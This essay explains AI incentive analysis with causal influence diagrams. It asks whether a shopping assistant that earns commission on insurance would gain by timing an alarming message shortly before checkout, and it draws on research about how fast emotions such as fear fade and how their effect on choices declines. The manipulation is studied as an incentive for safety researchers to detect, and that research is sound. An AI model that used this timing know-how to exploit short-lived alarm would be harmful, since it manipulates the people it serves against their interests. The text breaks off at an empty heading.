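# Short-lived emotions and the timing of an AI system's incentive to provoke them

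## What is a causal influence diagram, and where does timing enter?

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what an AI system chooses, which features of the world the choice affects, and the quantity that the system's designers have set it to maximise. AI safety researchers draw these graphs to find out, before anyone deploys a system, whether it would score better by influencing something people want it to leave alone, such as a user's political opinions or the instruction to shut down. A user's emotions are another example, but unlike opinions, they may last only a few minutes.

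Suppose the operator of a travel site's shopping assistant earns a commission whenever a customer adds cancellation insurance at checkout. The assistant can send a customer a message about stranded passengers and lost deposits either an hour or a minute before she reaches the checkout. If the message works by alarming her, sending it later probably earns more, because an hour gives the alarm time to subside. An analysis of the assistant's incentives ought to reflect that difference, but the usual way of drawing a causal influence diagram leaves it out.

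### Nodes, arrows and functions

*Agent Incentives* (2021), a paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues, gives the definitions in common use. A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that every arrow has a direction and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. The nodes are variables. A decision node marks a point where the system makes a choice, such as which message to send. A utility node holds a number that the system maximises (if there are several, it maximises their sum). All other nodes are structure nodes, which older papers call chance nodes. By convention, decisions appear as rectangles, utilities as octagons and structure nodes as circles.

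An arrow into a structure node or a utility node represents a causal effect, so changing the variable at its tail may change the variable at its head. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the system observes the variable at its tail before it chooses. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* with a program that recommends a daily calorie intake. The right intake depends on how active the person is, but the program cannot observe activity directly, so its information link comes from the step count on a fitness tracker.

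The most relevant example in *Agent Incentives* is a content recommender. The system decides which posts to show, and its utility is the number of clicks. The user's opinion lies between the two in the diagram, because the posts may shift it and it affects what the user clicks on. An arrow also runs directly from posts to clicks, since people click on some posts whatever their opinions. The system observes a model of the user's earlier opinions before it chooses, and an information link represents this observation.

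The graph shows which variables can affect which others, but not how strong each effect is or whether it is positive or negative. A structural causal influence model adds this information by giving every structure node and utility node a structural function, a rule that computes the node's value from its parents' values and a random term of its own. The random terms are independent of one another and stand for whatever the diagram leaves out, such as the user having slept badly. The decision node has a policy instead of a structural function. A policy is a rule for choosing based on what the system observes, and it is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

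Suppose a recommender chooses between political and apolitical posts, and only political posts stir up the user's opinions. A session gets four clicks by default, plus one if the posts are political and three if the user's opinions are stirred up. Political posts then get eight clicks and apolitical posts get four, so the optimal policy is to show political posts. Three of the four extra clicks come from the posts' effect on the user's opinions.

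### The instrumental control incentive

The central concept is the instrumental control incentive, which is present on a variable when the agent's decision can change its expected utility through that variable. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains the idea with two copies of the decision. One copy influences the world only through the variable in question, and the other influences it in every other way. The incentive is present if the first copy affects the agent's utility.

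They also show what the concept excludes, using the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would like to control the weather because it affects the grass, but his sprinkler can't change the weather, so he has no instrumental control incentive on it. He does have one on the greenness of the grass. An agent can have this incentive only on a variable that it can influence and that affects what it is maximising.

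In symbols, let $D$ be the decision, $X$ the variable, $U$ the utility, and $pa_D$ what the agent observes before deciding. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid pa_D\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid pa_D\,].$$

The right-hand side is the policy's ordinary expected utility. On the left, $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have taken had the decision been $d$. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility when $X$ takes that value but everything else still responds to the policy's actual decision, so $d$ affects utility only through $X$.

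For the recommender, the right-hand side is eight clicks. The left-hand side is the number of clicks if the political posts stay on the screen but the user has the opinions she would have had after seeing apolitical ones. That number is five, because the three clicks that came from stirred-up opinions disappear. The two sides differ, so the incentive is present on the user's opinions.

The formula has a "not equal" sign where one might expect "less than", so an incentive exists whenever the two sides differ. Suppose that political posts put people off and lose four clicks instead of bringing one. Showing them now then yields three clicks in total, against four for apolitical posts, so the optimal policy is to show apolitical posts. But a recommender that could show apolitical posts and still have the user's opinions stirred up would get seven. Because four and seven differ, the definition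 counts this as an incentive, even though the optimal policy stirs nobody up. A system with an incentive in this sense may therefore not act on it.

Having an incentive also does not imply having a motive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which gives a formal account of intention in the same kind of model, distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, from incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over the variable. The shopping assistant may have an incentive to influence the customer's alarm even if neither its engineers nor the assistant itself meant to frighten her.

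### What a path in the graph establishes

The first check can be done without knowing the functions. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses the same criterion to make the vague notion of a system's "incentives" precise enough for a definition of manipulation. *MONA* (2025), on a training method meant to stop systems from gaming their rewards over several steps, restates the criterion as a lemma.

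One half of the proof is simple. If no such path exists, then either there is no path from the decision to $X$, so $X$ would have the same value under any decision, or there is no path from $X$ to the utility, so the value of $X$ doesn't affect the utility. In either case, both sides of the formula are equal whatever the functions are.

The other half of the proof shows that a path is enough for some model to contain the incentive, by constructing such a model. Let every variable on the path be 0 or 1, and let each node after the decision copy the node before it. The utility then equals the decision, so the optimal policy is to choose 1. If $X$ is instead given the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the nodes after it copy that 0 to the end of the path. The utility falls from 1 to 0, so this model contains the incentive.

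That construction guarantees that at least one model compatible with the graph contains the incentive, but not that the model of a particular recommender does. In the example above, suppose stirred-up opinions bring no extra clicks. The optimal policy still shows political posts and gets five clicks, but it would also get five if the user's opinions were those that apolitical posts would have produced. The incentive is gone, though the graph is unchanged. The model in the proof is also unusually favourable to the incentive because influence passes from node to node without any loss. An emotion that fades before it can affect a choice is very far from such perfect copying.

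The criterion is strongest when it rules out an incentive. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, says that the graphical criteria exclude incentives from structure alone and that, for single decisions, they are complete, meaning they exclude every incentive that structure alone can exclude. Where a path exists, the analyst still has to find out what the functions are to tell whether there is an incentive.

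*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) noted that existing work on incentive criteria covered one agent making one decision. This restriction matters for timing because an assistant that could send a message at any minute of the last hour faces sixty decisions. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways of extending the analysis to such cases, but are satisfied with neither. The first is to hold all the decisions but one fixed and analyse the remaining one. Real policies adapt, however, so an assistant that has already sent its warning at minute ten might act differently at minute fifty-nine. The second is to treat the whole schedule of messages as one decision. This is legitimate when there is only one agent, but the analyst can then no longer tell which of the decisions an incentive belongs to. For the shopping assistant, the analysis could not show whether the incentive is at minute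 ten or minute fifty-nine, which is what we want to know.

### Emotion as a node

Applying this to emotions takes no new theory. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and his co-authors mention in passing that a recommender might gain by inducing strong emotions in its users. Their diagram has a node for opinions and none for emotions, but the path has the same shape in both cases.

Psychologists generally use "emotion" to mean a fairly brief reaction to something in particular, such as the customer's alarm at the thought of losing her deposit. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything. Arousal is how activated the body and mind are during an emotion, whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. Panic and elation are both high in arousal, while quiet contentment is low.

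Arousal is the easiest of the three to treat as a variable because it is a single quantity that rises and falls. But an excited customer and a panicked one could have the same arousal and behave quite differently at the checkout. This matters little for the assistant's warning, because the only emotion it could plausibly provoke is alarm.

The diagram for the shopping assistant then needs four nodes:

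```
[ Message ] ---> ( Arousal ) ---> ( Person's choice ) ---> < Utility >
  decision         structure          structure              utility
```

The customer's choice is a structure node, even though the customer is deciding something, because the diagram describes the assistant's decision problem. In that problem, the customer's choice is part of the environment and responds to what comes before it. The decision node is the place in the diagram where the AI system chooses its message. The decision point is the moment when the person makes the choice that the system's utility depends on, here the click on "add insurance" or "no thanks".

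A fuller diagram would add a direct arrow from the message to the choice, because a warning about cancelled flights also carries information, and a customer may calmly buy insurance because of it. Leaving that arrow out does not affect the criterion, which needs only one path through arousal. It would matter for the size of the effect, because the formula counts only the purchases that depend on the customer's alarm, not those she would have made anyway after reading the facts.

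Under the path criterion, the four-node diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on both arousal and the person's choice. Removing any one of the three arrows makes the incentive on arousal impossible, whatever functions are assigned to the nodes. For example, there would be no last arrow if the operator earned the same amount whatever the customer bought.

The same diagram describes an assistant that sends its warning a minute before checkout and one that sends it an hour before. For the one-minute case, an analyst would write a structural function in which the choice responds strongly to the message's effect on arousal. For the one-hour case, the analyst might write one in which the choice hardly responds, or doesn't respond at all. Timing therefore enters the model only as an unstated assumption behind these functions.

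The formalism allows a time index. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* adapts a recommender diagram by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which the posts and the user's state carry time labels. In that diagram, a system that maximises the sum of its rewards has an incentive to influence the user's later states so that later rewards are easier to obtain. *MONA* also numbers the states, and it applies the criterion to one action at a time. Under this criterion, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, has a control incentive on the current state and every later state. But the labels in these diagrams give only the order of the steps, not whether a step lasts a second or a day, and an emotion present at one step may be gone by the next if the step is long enough.

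The four-node diagram has no labels. Its first arrow runs from the message to arousal and its second from arousal to the choice, but the diagram doesn't show when the message goes out.

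## How quickly do emotions rise and fade?

The shopping assistant gains from sending its warning late only if the customer's alarm would otherwise fade before checkout. Psychologists have disagreed about how long emotions last. Paul Ekman held that they last only seconds. Nico Frijda and three co-authors replied in 1991 that they can also last for minutes, hours or days. Verduyn, Van Mechelen and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Appraised Mismatch and the Duration of Negative Emotions*, side with Frijda. They cite a survey in which 1,200 Swiss citizens described the most intense emotion they had felt the day before. Over 35% of these emotions had lasted more than an hour, and only 8% a few seconds.

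Much of this gap arises because the two sides were timing different things. *Embedding Research on Emotion Duration in a Network Model* (Lange, 2023) explains that Ekman had in mind a brief response in which feelings, thoughts, physiology, motivation and expression all change together. The Swiss respondents reported how long they went on feeling something, and anger can last for hours after a frown disappears.

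Manfred Clynes, a concert pianist and neuropsychologist, suggested how the two timescales might fit together. According to *Music Lessons for the Study of Affect* (McCrae, 2021), he considered a single expression, such as a smile or a sigh, the natural unit of emotion and thought longer episodes consisted of many repetitions of it. He asked people to express emotions by pressing a pressure gauge with a finger. One press of anger took about two seconds, and when people kept expressing the same emotion, the feeling began to fade after about four minutes. Few independent researchers have tried to replicate his work, and their results were mixed.

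### The body's response

Skin conductance, a common measure of arousal, rises when the sweat glands become active. *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) Morphologies and Prediction of Engagement* measured how long participants' skin conductance took to start rising after a grey screen switched abruptly to a video. The delay averaged 2.87 seconds over three videos, within the typical range of one to five seconds. A warning that appeared one second before a user clicked would probably come too late to alarm them.

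Each electrodermal response is a pulse that lasts only seconds. *Electrodermal activity patient simulator* gives the rule of thumb that a couple of pulses per minute indicate a relaxed person and more than twenty indicate an aroused one. Someone can therefore stay aroused for a long time even though each pulse is brief.

Heart rate and blood pressure can take longer to recover. *Decreased reaction time variability is associated with greater cardiovascular responses* reports measurements from 262 people before, during and after acute mental stress. Their average heart rate rose from 67 to 76 beats per minute and was back at 66 twenty minutes after the stress ended. That was the first recovery measurement, so their heart rate may have fallen much earlier. Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, rose from 127 to 159 and was still at 138 after both twenty and seventy-five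 minutes. Heart rate and blood pressure can thus recover at very different speeds in the same people, and neither shows whether anyone still felt stressed.

### What people report

Most figures for the length of whole episodes come from questionnaires. In *Which emotions last longest and why*, Verduyn and Lavrijsen (2014) compared 27 emotions by asking 233 secondary-school pupils to each recall recent episodes of nine of them. Half the pupils reported the time until they first stopped feeling the emotion, and the other half reported the time until they had fully recovered from the event. In *Intensity and Duration of Negative Emotions*, Brans and Verduyn (2014) asked 408 first-year psychology students similar questions about six negative emotions, using the first definition. Verduyn, Van Mechelen and their co-authors reanalysed answers from 2,921 students in 37 countries, who had given the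 duration as "a few minutes", "an hour", "several hours" or "a day or more".

| Emotion | Verduyn and Lavrijsen: median hours until it first stopped | Verduyn and Lavrijsen: median hours until full recovery | Brans and Verduyn: typical hours until it first stopped | Verduyn and colleagues: lasted a few minutes | Verduyn and colleagues: lasted a day or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shame | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 29% | 35% |
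| Fear | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 31% | 28% |
| Anger | 24 | 2 | 2.5 | 20% | 35% |
| Joy | 6 | 35 | not studied | not studied | not studied |
| Sadness | 48 | 120 | 18 | 5% | 74% |

Brans and Verduyn averaged the logarithms of the durations so that a few very long episodes would not dominate the result. The typical durations in the table are their averages converted back into hours.

These figures are rough, as the two medians for anger show. People can't fully recover from an emotion before it first stops, yet the pupils who timed full recovery reported much shorter anger than those who timed the first stop. Different pupils answered under each definition, and each median comes from only about forty episodes. The order of the emotions is more reliable. Sadness lasted longest in all three studies, while fear and shame were among the shorter emotions. Verduyn and Lavrijsen's order also agrees with diary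 studies such as Verduyn, Van Mechelen and Tuerlinckx's *The Relation Between Event Processing and the Duration of Emotional Experience*. Participants in that study reported the length of their emotions every day for five days, so they had less time to forget.

Duration varies at least as much within an emotion as between emotions. In the sample from 37 countries, 31% of fears lasted a few minutes and 28% lasted a day or more. In Brans and Verduyn's data, fears within one standard deviation of the average lasted from under four minutes to about fifteen hours.

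These durations probably overstate how long the kind of alarm a shopping assistant might provoke would last. The international questionnaire asked for strong emotions that people remembered vividly, and 65% of the episodes had happened months or years earlier. Few people would remember a brief worry about a flight booking for that long.

### What makes an episode longer or shorter

Verduyn and Lavrijsen found that emotions last longer when they typically concern important events and when people ruminate, or keep thinking about their feelings and the consequences of what happened. Together, these factors accounted for 43% of the differences in duration between emotions. Intense emotions also lasted longer, and importance and rumination accounted for 13% of the differences beyond what intensity explained.

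Importance also affects how long a given emotion lasts. Verduyn and colleagues found that all six negative emotions in the international sample lasted longer when the event hindered the person's goals. Duration correlated moderately with intensity, from 0.23 for fear to 0.48 for shame, so a strong fear may still be brief.

The review *Cardiovascular Disease and Psychiatric Comorbidity* reports laboratory evidence that worry and rumination generally delay the recovery of heart rate and blood pressure after stress.

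Brans and Verduyn cite earlier studies in which distraction and reappraisal shortened emotions. Reappraisal means looking at the event in a different light, as when the customer recalls that airlines seldom cancel flights on her route. In the international sample, episodes were shorter when people had pretended that nothing important had happened and tried to think of something else. After the researchers controlled for intensity, however, this held only for fear, disgust and shame. A questionnaire also cannot show whether distraction shortened the emotion or was easier because the emotion was already fading. Pleasant emotions may also help. *The Power of an Infant's Smile* describes an "undoing" effect, in which positive emotions speed up the body's recovery from negative ones.

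### Exponential decay

A message on a travel site is a mild provocation, and the closest evidence comes from people reading online. In *The Dynamics of Emotions in Online Interaction* (Garcia, Kappas and colleagues, 2016), 91 students read forum threads at home and another 53 read them in a laboratory. After each thread, the students rated their arousal and their valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. Arousal rose after emotional threads, both positive and negative.

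The researchers then estimated how quickly these feelings returned to a baseline, the level at which a person settles when nothing provokes her. They used a model of exponential decay, in which an emotion loses the same share of its remaining strength every minute. If $x_0$ is its strength at the peak and $b$ the baseline, its strength $t$ minutes later is

$$x(t) = b + (x_0 - b)\,e^{-\gamma t}.$$

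An emotion's half-life, the time it takes to fall halfway back to baseline, is $\ln 2/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the decay rate. Garcia and colleagues estimated a decay rate of 0.367 per minute for valence and 0.414 for arousal, so both half-lives are under two minutes. These emotions were weak, and the students went straight on to another thread, which may have distracted them. The arousal model also explained only 28% of the variation in how arousal changed.

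In *Does putting your emotions into words make you feel better?*, Fan, Varamesh and colleagues (2018) used a much larger sample of 109,943 tweets in which people wrote that they felt good, sad, terrible or something similar. They used software to score how positive or negative the same people's other tweets were in the six hours before and after. On average, the half-life after the tweet was eleven minutes for positive feeling and five minutes for negative feeling. Whole episodes lasted about an hour and a half.

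The five-minute figure is how long average valence took to recover halfway from its lowest point to normal. Fan and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to this recovery, but the curve is almost straight over the nine minutes it covers, so the fit is weak evidence that negative feeling decays exponentially. Writing about the feeling may also have shortened it, since earlier experiments found that putting distress into words reduces it.

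If time advances in steps, the same model gives the carry-over, which is the share of an emotion's intensity above baseline that remains after one step. For a step of length $\Delta$ and a half-life of $h$, the carry-over is $2^{-\Delta/h}$. With an assumed half-life of five minutes, it is 87% for a one-minute step and about 0.02% for a one-hour step. With a half-life of one hour, it is 99% for a one-minute step and 50% for a one-hour step.

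Psychologists use a related concept, emotional inertia, for the tendency of a person's feelings at one moment to persist to the next. They usually estimate it by prompting people on their phones several times a day to rate their feelings. If the prompts come an hour or more apart, a feeling of alarm with a half-life of five minutes will normally have disappeared before the next one. The approach has had limited success even for its usual purpose, predicting well-being. McCrae describes a reanalysis of several studies in which measures of how feelings change over time added little to what people's average feelings already predicted.

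### Where real episodes depart from the curve

The decay formula starts at the peak, so it doesn't describe how the emotion builds. In the tweets that Fan and colleagues studied, negative feeling began to build about an hour before people announced it, and positive feeling about forty minutes before. A message that worked this slowly would have the most effect if it were sent some time before the decision. But nobody knows what provoked those feelings, and the slow build-up in the average may reflect a series of small annoyances rather than a slow response to one provocation.

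An emotion doesn't have to fade smoothly after its peak. In Lange's network model, the components of an emotion act on one another. For example, an insult makes someone feel hostile, the hostility makes him frown, and frowning makes him feel more hostile. Lange simulated episodes of fear and awe in which a provoking event activated all the components and then gradually receded. When the connections were strong, the components kept reactivating one another, and the emotion stayed near full strength before dropping abruptly. Weaker connections produced a shorter episode.

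An average over thousands of people cannot show whether each person's emotion fades gradually or stops suddenly. If emotions stopped suddenly, but at a different moment for each person, the average would still decline smoothly. A half-life of five minutes could then mean that after five minutes half the customers were still fully alarmed and the rest were calm. The difference might not matter for an assistant that sends everyone the same message. An assistant that could tell which customers were still alarmed would have more to gain if emotions stopped suddenly.

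Emotions can also return after they stop. Across all 27 emotions in Verduyn and Lavrijsen's study, the median time until an emotion first stopped was two hours, while the median time until full recovery was five hours. The gap suggests that many episodes have a second peak, perhaps because the person starts thinking about the event again.

A new event can have the same effect. *Unveiling the dynamics of emotions in society* (Sener, Akpinar and Ataman, 2023) tracked emotional words in over five million tweets from Turkey. Anger rose after a bombing on 10 December 2016, subsided over the following days and rose again on 17 December, the day of a suspected car bombing. The study describes a whole society over days, but a second warning could also revive a single customer's alarm. Garcia and colleagues' model allows for this by including a term for outside influences, so it can represent renewed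 provocation alongside decay.

### Which emotions fit a short window

The lag is the time between the provocation of an emotion and the decision point. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an emotion decays exponentially and that people stop noticing it when it falls to a tenth of its peak strength. With Brans and Verduyn's typical durations, the share of peak strength left after an hour would be about 3% for shame, 9% for fear, 40% for anger and 88% for sadness. After one minute, more than 90% of each emotion would remain.

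By this reasoning, fear and shame fit a window of minutes, as does disgust, which typically lasted half an hour in the same study. Surprise and irritation are probably similar, since Verduyn and Lavrijsen found both among the shortest emotions. An assistant that relied on sadness would lose little by acting an hour early. The same seems true of hope, which had a median of about a day in the pupils' reports. Anger is harder to classify because its medians conflict.

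The customer's alarm about next month's cancelled flight seems closer to anxiety than to fear, as these studies use the words. Verduyn and Lavrijsen told their pupils that fear is about something present, such as a spider in front of them, and anxiety is about something still to come, such as a speech they have to give. Anxiety lasted significantly longer than fear, with a median of four hours until it first stopped and 24 hours until full recovery.

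Most travellers presumably care less about the deposit on a weekend trip than a pupil does about a speech in front of the class, so the customer's anxiety is likely to be shorter than the pupil's. How long it lasts will depend partly on what she does next. It may fade within minutes if she goes back to comparing hotels, as the forum readers' feelings did, but if she spends the hour imagining herself stranded at an airport, it may be as strong at checkout as when the warning arrived.

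## Does an emotion's effect on a choice fade with the emotion?

The warning may still affect what the customer buys even if she is calm again by the time she reaches the checkout. She may buy insurance because she decided to while she was alarmed. Her alarm may also outlast its influence on her choices. She may still feel uneasy but disregard the feeling because she realises that a sales message caused it. Sending the warning late has an advantage only if its influence fades.

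The effect of a good mood on people's willingness to help faded with time in a field experiment that Isen, Clark and Schwartz published in 1976. Andrade and Ariely (2009), in *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making*, describe how the experimenters went door to door handing out a free gift, and the same people later received a phone call asking for help. People who had received the gift were more willing to help than people who had not, but the difference shrank as more time passed between the gift and the call, and it was weaker after 20 minutes. Andrade and Ariely write that the good mood had "supposedly" faded by then, so the link between the fading mood and the fading helpfulness is an inference.

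The emotion in this experiment was incidental, meaning that its cause was unrelated to the choice it influenced. A free gift doesn't make a stranger's request more deserving. The shopping assistant's warning, however, is relevant to the choice, because the insurance covers cancelled flights.

### Waiting before answering an unfair offer

Economists have used the ultimatum game to study how anger's influence on choices changes over time. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money with another player, the receiver. If the receiver accepts, both get the proposed amounts, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. Rejecting a low offer costs her money, yet Andrade and Ariely report that receivers typically reject about half of offers worth 20% to 30% of the sum. Low offers make people angry, and angrier people reject more of them. If anger's influence fades, receivers who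 have to wait before answering should accept more low offers.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, found that a short delay made people much more likely to accept low offers of money. They paired up 168 Maastricht undergraduates, and the proposer in each pair divided ten euros. Half the receivers answered the offer at once and then filled in a questionnaire. The others saw the offer, filled in the questionnaire and then answered, on average ten minutes later. The delay raised the acceptance rate from 0% to 66% for one-euro offers and from 16% to 75% for two-euro offers. It made no significant difference for higher offers.

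Each condition had only 42 receivers, and only some of them got a low offer, so each of these percentages is based on a small group. Grimm and Mengel also report no measurements of anger. Receivers may have calmed down during the ten minutes, but they may also have used the time to work out that one euro is better than nothing.

In this game the proposer, who profits if the receiver accepts, should want her to wait before answering. Given the acceptance rates in the experiment, a proposer would have earned the most by offering five euros to someone who answered immediately but only one euro to someone who answered after ten minutes. The shopping assistant should instead want the shopper to decide immediately, because the emotion makes the choice it profits from more likely.

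Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, tried a much longer wait with far more people and found a much smaller effect. In their online experiment with 1,250 participants, proposers could offer to split ten euros equally or to keep eight and give the receiver two. Receivers gave an answer and then learned that they could change it 24 hours later. Of the 94 who got the unequal offer in cash, 40 rejected it at first and 37 rejected it a day later. Another 112 got the same offer in lottery tickets, each worth one euro on average but with a small chance of winning 500. Their rejections fell from 31 to 23.

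The researchers call the drop in the lottery group significant, with a p-value of 0.029. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.) However, their test was one-sided, so it counted only changes in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the same numbers gives about 0.06. The contrast between the groups is also weak, with a net change of eight people in one and three in the other.

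Unlike Grimm and Mengel's delayed receivers, those in the experiment by Oechssler and colleagues had already decided when the wait began. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to reverse a decision, in which case the experiment understates the effect of waiting.

Some of the anger may also have lasted the full day. Participants with the unequal offer recalled feeling more anger when they made their final decision than those with the equal one did. The cash and lottery groups did not differ significantly in recalled anger, so greater calming is unlikely to explain why lottery players changed their minds more often. Nine of the eleven who switched to accepting said, in varying words, that two tickets were better than none.

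Over a few seconds, waiting can have the opposite effect. Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014), in *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, made receivers wait between one and fifteen seconds. Receivers rejected 90:10 splits however long they waited, but rejected 60:40 splits more often after longer delays. Fifteen seconds gives anger little time to subside, and since arousal takes a few seconds to build, some receivers may have been getting angrier while they waited.

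The influence of a low wage seems to fade much more slowly. *Reciprocity under brief and long time delays* (2020) compared workers who chose how hard to work within a few hours of learning their wage with others who chose several weeks later. Wages affected effort less after the long delay, and the difference apparently came from the workers with low wages. This fits resentment wearing off over weeks, though the workers may also have gotten used to the wage.

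### Does waiting work by calming people down?

Wang, Sivanathan and colleagues (2011), in *Retribution and emotional regulation*, tested this in five experiments on punishment. People who had to wait were less willing to pay to punish someone who had failed to cooperate, which the researchers attribute to a drop in negative emotion. Those who had a distracting task during the delay punished less, while those who dwelt on their feelings punished more. This is expected if an emotion's influence fades with the emotion, because dwelling on feelings prolongs them. The result for reappraisal is harder to explain, because it tends to shorten emotions as distraction does, yet the delay made no difference to punishment among people who used it.

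*The effects of time delay in reciprocity games* (Neo, Yu and colleagues, 2013) also reports fewer rejections in the ultimatum game after a delay, but its other results fit the calming explanation less well. In a follow-up, people who waited reported more satisfaction and less disappointment. But the more satisfied people were more likely to reject the offer, the opposite of what we would expect if waiting reduced rejections by making people feel better. In an investment game, where one person entrusts money to another, who then decides how much to return, a delay before that decision had no effect.

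*Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict* measured both the feeling and the behaviour. Couples competed in a reaction-time game, and the winner of each round chose the level of a blast for the loser. In a follow-up study, forced breaks greatly reduced negative emotion between the announcement of the winner and the choice of blast, with an effect size of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. When negative emotion was high, winners who had to take a break chose lower blasts, but the effect size was only 0.12. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures a change between two moments and the second a difference between two conditions. Still, a large drop in a feeling evidently need not bring an equally large change in behaviour.

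Most of these experiments compare only two delays, so they can show that an influence weakened but not whether it weakened exponentially or with the same half-life as the feeling.

### Choices during a football game

Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2020), in *Short-term fluctuations in incidental happiness and economic decision-making*, had people make the same decisions repeatedly while their mood went up and down. Sixty-four adults watched one of two American football games in a New York sports bar. About fifteen times, mostly during commercial breaks, they rated their happiness and made four decisions:

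- how much of $40 to give to a charity
- how much to pay for a product, such as headphones
- how much to pay for a 50% chance of winning $40
- how much money to entrust to another participant, or to return to one who had trusted them.

At the end, a computer picked one decision from one of these rounds and carried it out with real money.

A third factor, such as having had a beer, might make people both happier and more generous, so the researchers used only the changes in happiness that went along with a team's changing chances of winning. Those chances should affect generosity only through mood, since participants reported that they had not bet on the game. When the game made people happier, they gave more to charity and trusted others more. The effects on buying the product and paying for the gamble went in the same direction but were not statistically significant. Buying the product is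 the decision most like buying insurance, so the study gives only weak support for applying its results to the travel site.

Participants could have repeated their earlier answers to be consistent, but their giving and trust still changed with the game. This suggests that a current mood can outweigh a choice made half an hour before, perhaps more easily when people know they will face the same question again at the next break. But the study doesn't show how long the effect of a touchdown lasted, because it relates each choice to happiness at that moment.

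The unclear result for gambles is relevant to Lerner and Keltner's well-known 2001 claim that fear makes people avoid risks, whereas anger makes them take more. Later research only partly supports this claim. In *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024) showed people a wildlife documentary, a frightening scene from *The Shining* or news reports about mad cow disease. They then measured how much each person valued a chance of winning £12. Compared with the documentary, both the horror scene and the news reports changed the valuations, but only among men.

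The horror scene increased fear, but how much fear a person reported had no detectable relation to how that person valued the gambles. After the news reports, none of the measured emotions reliably predicted the valuations. Participants described their emotions only after valuing the gambles, so some may have misremembered them. If they remembered accurately, the films must have affected the valuations through something else. An analyst who drew a path from the film to the choice through a node called "fear" might then be right that the film influences the choice but wrong about how.

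*Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* looked at how fearful or angry people generally are, not what they felt at the moment. Neither trait predicted risk taking on its own. The pattern that Lerner and Keltner described appeared among people who seldom step back and look at negative events from a distance, and it was reversed among those who often do.

### An angry choice that outlasts the anger

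Andrade and Ariely tested whether a choice made in anger can affect later choices once the anger is gone. They told 110 students to expect four short, unrelated studies. The students who would be receivers in an ultimatum game first watched five minutes of film. One group saw a scene in which an employee smashes his firm's architectural models after an arrogant boss fires him, and the other saw a clip from the sitcom *Friends*. Both groups then wrote about a similar experience of their own. On a nine-point scale, anger averaged 5.2 in the first group and 1.3 in the second.

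Each receiver then got an offer of either $2.50 or $7.50 out of $10, but didn't know that these were the proposer's only options. Most proposers (93%) offered $2.50, and the analysis covers the 51 receivers who got that offer. Of the angry receivers, 73% rejected it, compared with 40% of the happy ones (p < 0.02).

Participants then spent 20 minutes on a memory task with neutral pictures. Afterwards, anger averaged 2.8 in the group that had been angry and 3.1 in the group that had been happy, so the difference had disappeared. The angry group had calmed down, but the happy group's anger had also more than doubled since the film, perhaps because of the unfair offer they had received in the meantime.

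The receivers then became proposers and played the ultimatum game again with new partners. Those who had been angry kept $5.80 for themselves on average, while those who had been happy kept $6.50 (p = 0.01). Of those who had been angry, 76% kept no more than $6, compared with 44% of those who had been happy. Leftover anger probably doesn't explain the difference, because anger generally makes people less generous.

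Andrade and Ariely suggest two explanations. One is behavioural consistency, the tendency to act in line with one's past actions. A student who has turned down an unfair offer, and doesn't realise that a film clip influenced her decision, may conclude that she cares about fairness and so make a fair offer when her turn comes. The other is false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many people think as we do. Having rejected a low offer herself, the student expects her partner to do the same, so she offers more to avoid ending up with nothing.

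A final round, the dictator game, was used to tell the two explanations apart. The students were proposers again, and the rules were the same except that the receiver had to accept. Proposers had no rejection to fear, so if false consensus were the whole explanation, the two groups should have kept the same amount. Those who had been angry kept $7.00 on average and those who had been happy kept $8.00, a difference that falls short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08). However, 58% of the angry group kept no more than $6, compared with 28% of the happy group, and this difference was significant.

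These results favour consistency, but Andrade and Ariely are cautious about them. The dictator game came only about a minute after the second ultimatum game and involved much the same decision, so some students may have repeated what they had just done without drawing a conclusion about their own values.

The researchers also checked whether the students' first choices explained their later offers. Students who had rejected the unfair offer made much fairer offers in the second ultimatum game (p < 0.001), and once the analysis controlled for that first choice, the film made no significant difference. That fits the idea that the anger kept influencing offers through the first choice, even after the anger had gone. But Andrade and Ariely randomly assigned only the films. People who have always cared about fairness would both reject unfair offers and make fair ones, and that alone would produce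 a strong correlation.

The sample was also small. The rejection rates correspond to 19 of 26 angry receivers and 10 of 25 happy ones. If two more angry receivers had accepted, the difference would not have been significant.

The experiment also does not show how long such a commitment lasts. Andrade and Ariely leave this open, but suspect that people may need a reminder of the earlier decision. They cite a classic study by Freedman and Fraser in which researchers asked people to put a large sign supporting safe driving on their front lawn. People who had signed a petition to keep California beautiful two weeks earlier were more likely to agree than people who had not been asked to sign one. That study shows that a small commitment can last two weeks, but nothing in it provoked an emotion, so it does not show whether a commitment made in anger or alarm would last as long.

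### Judging something while emotional

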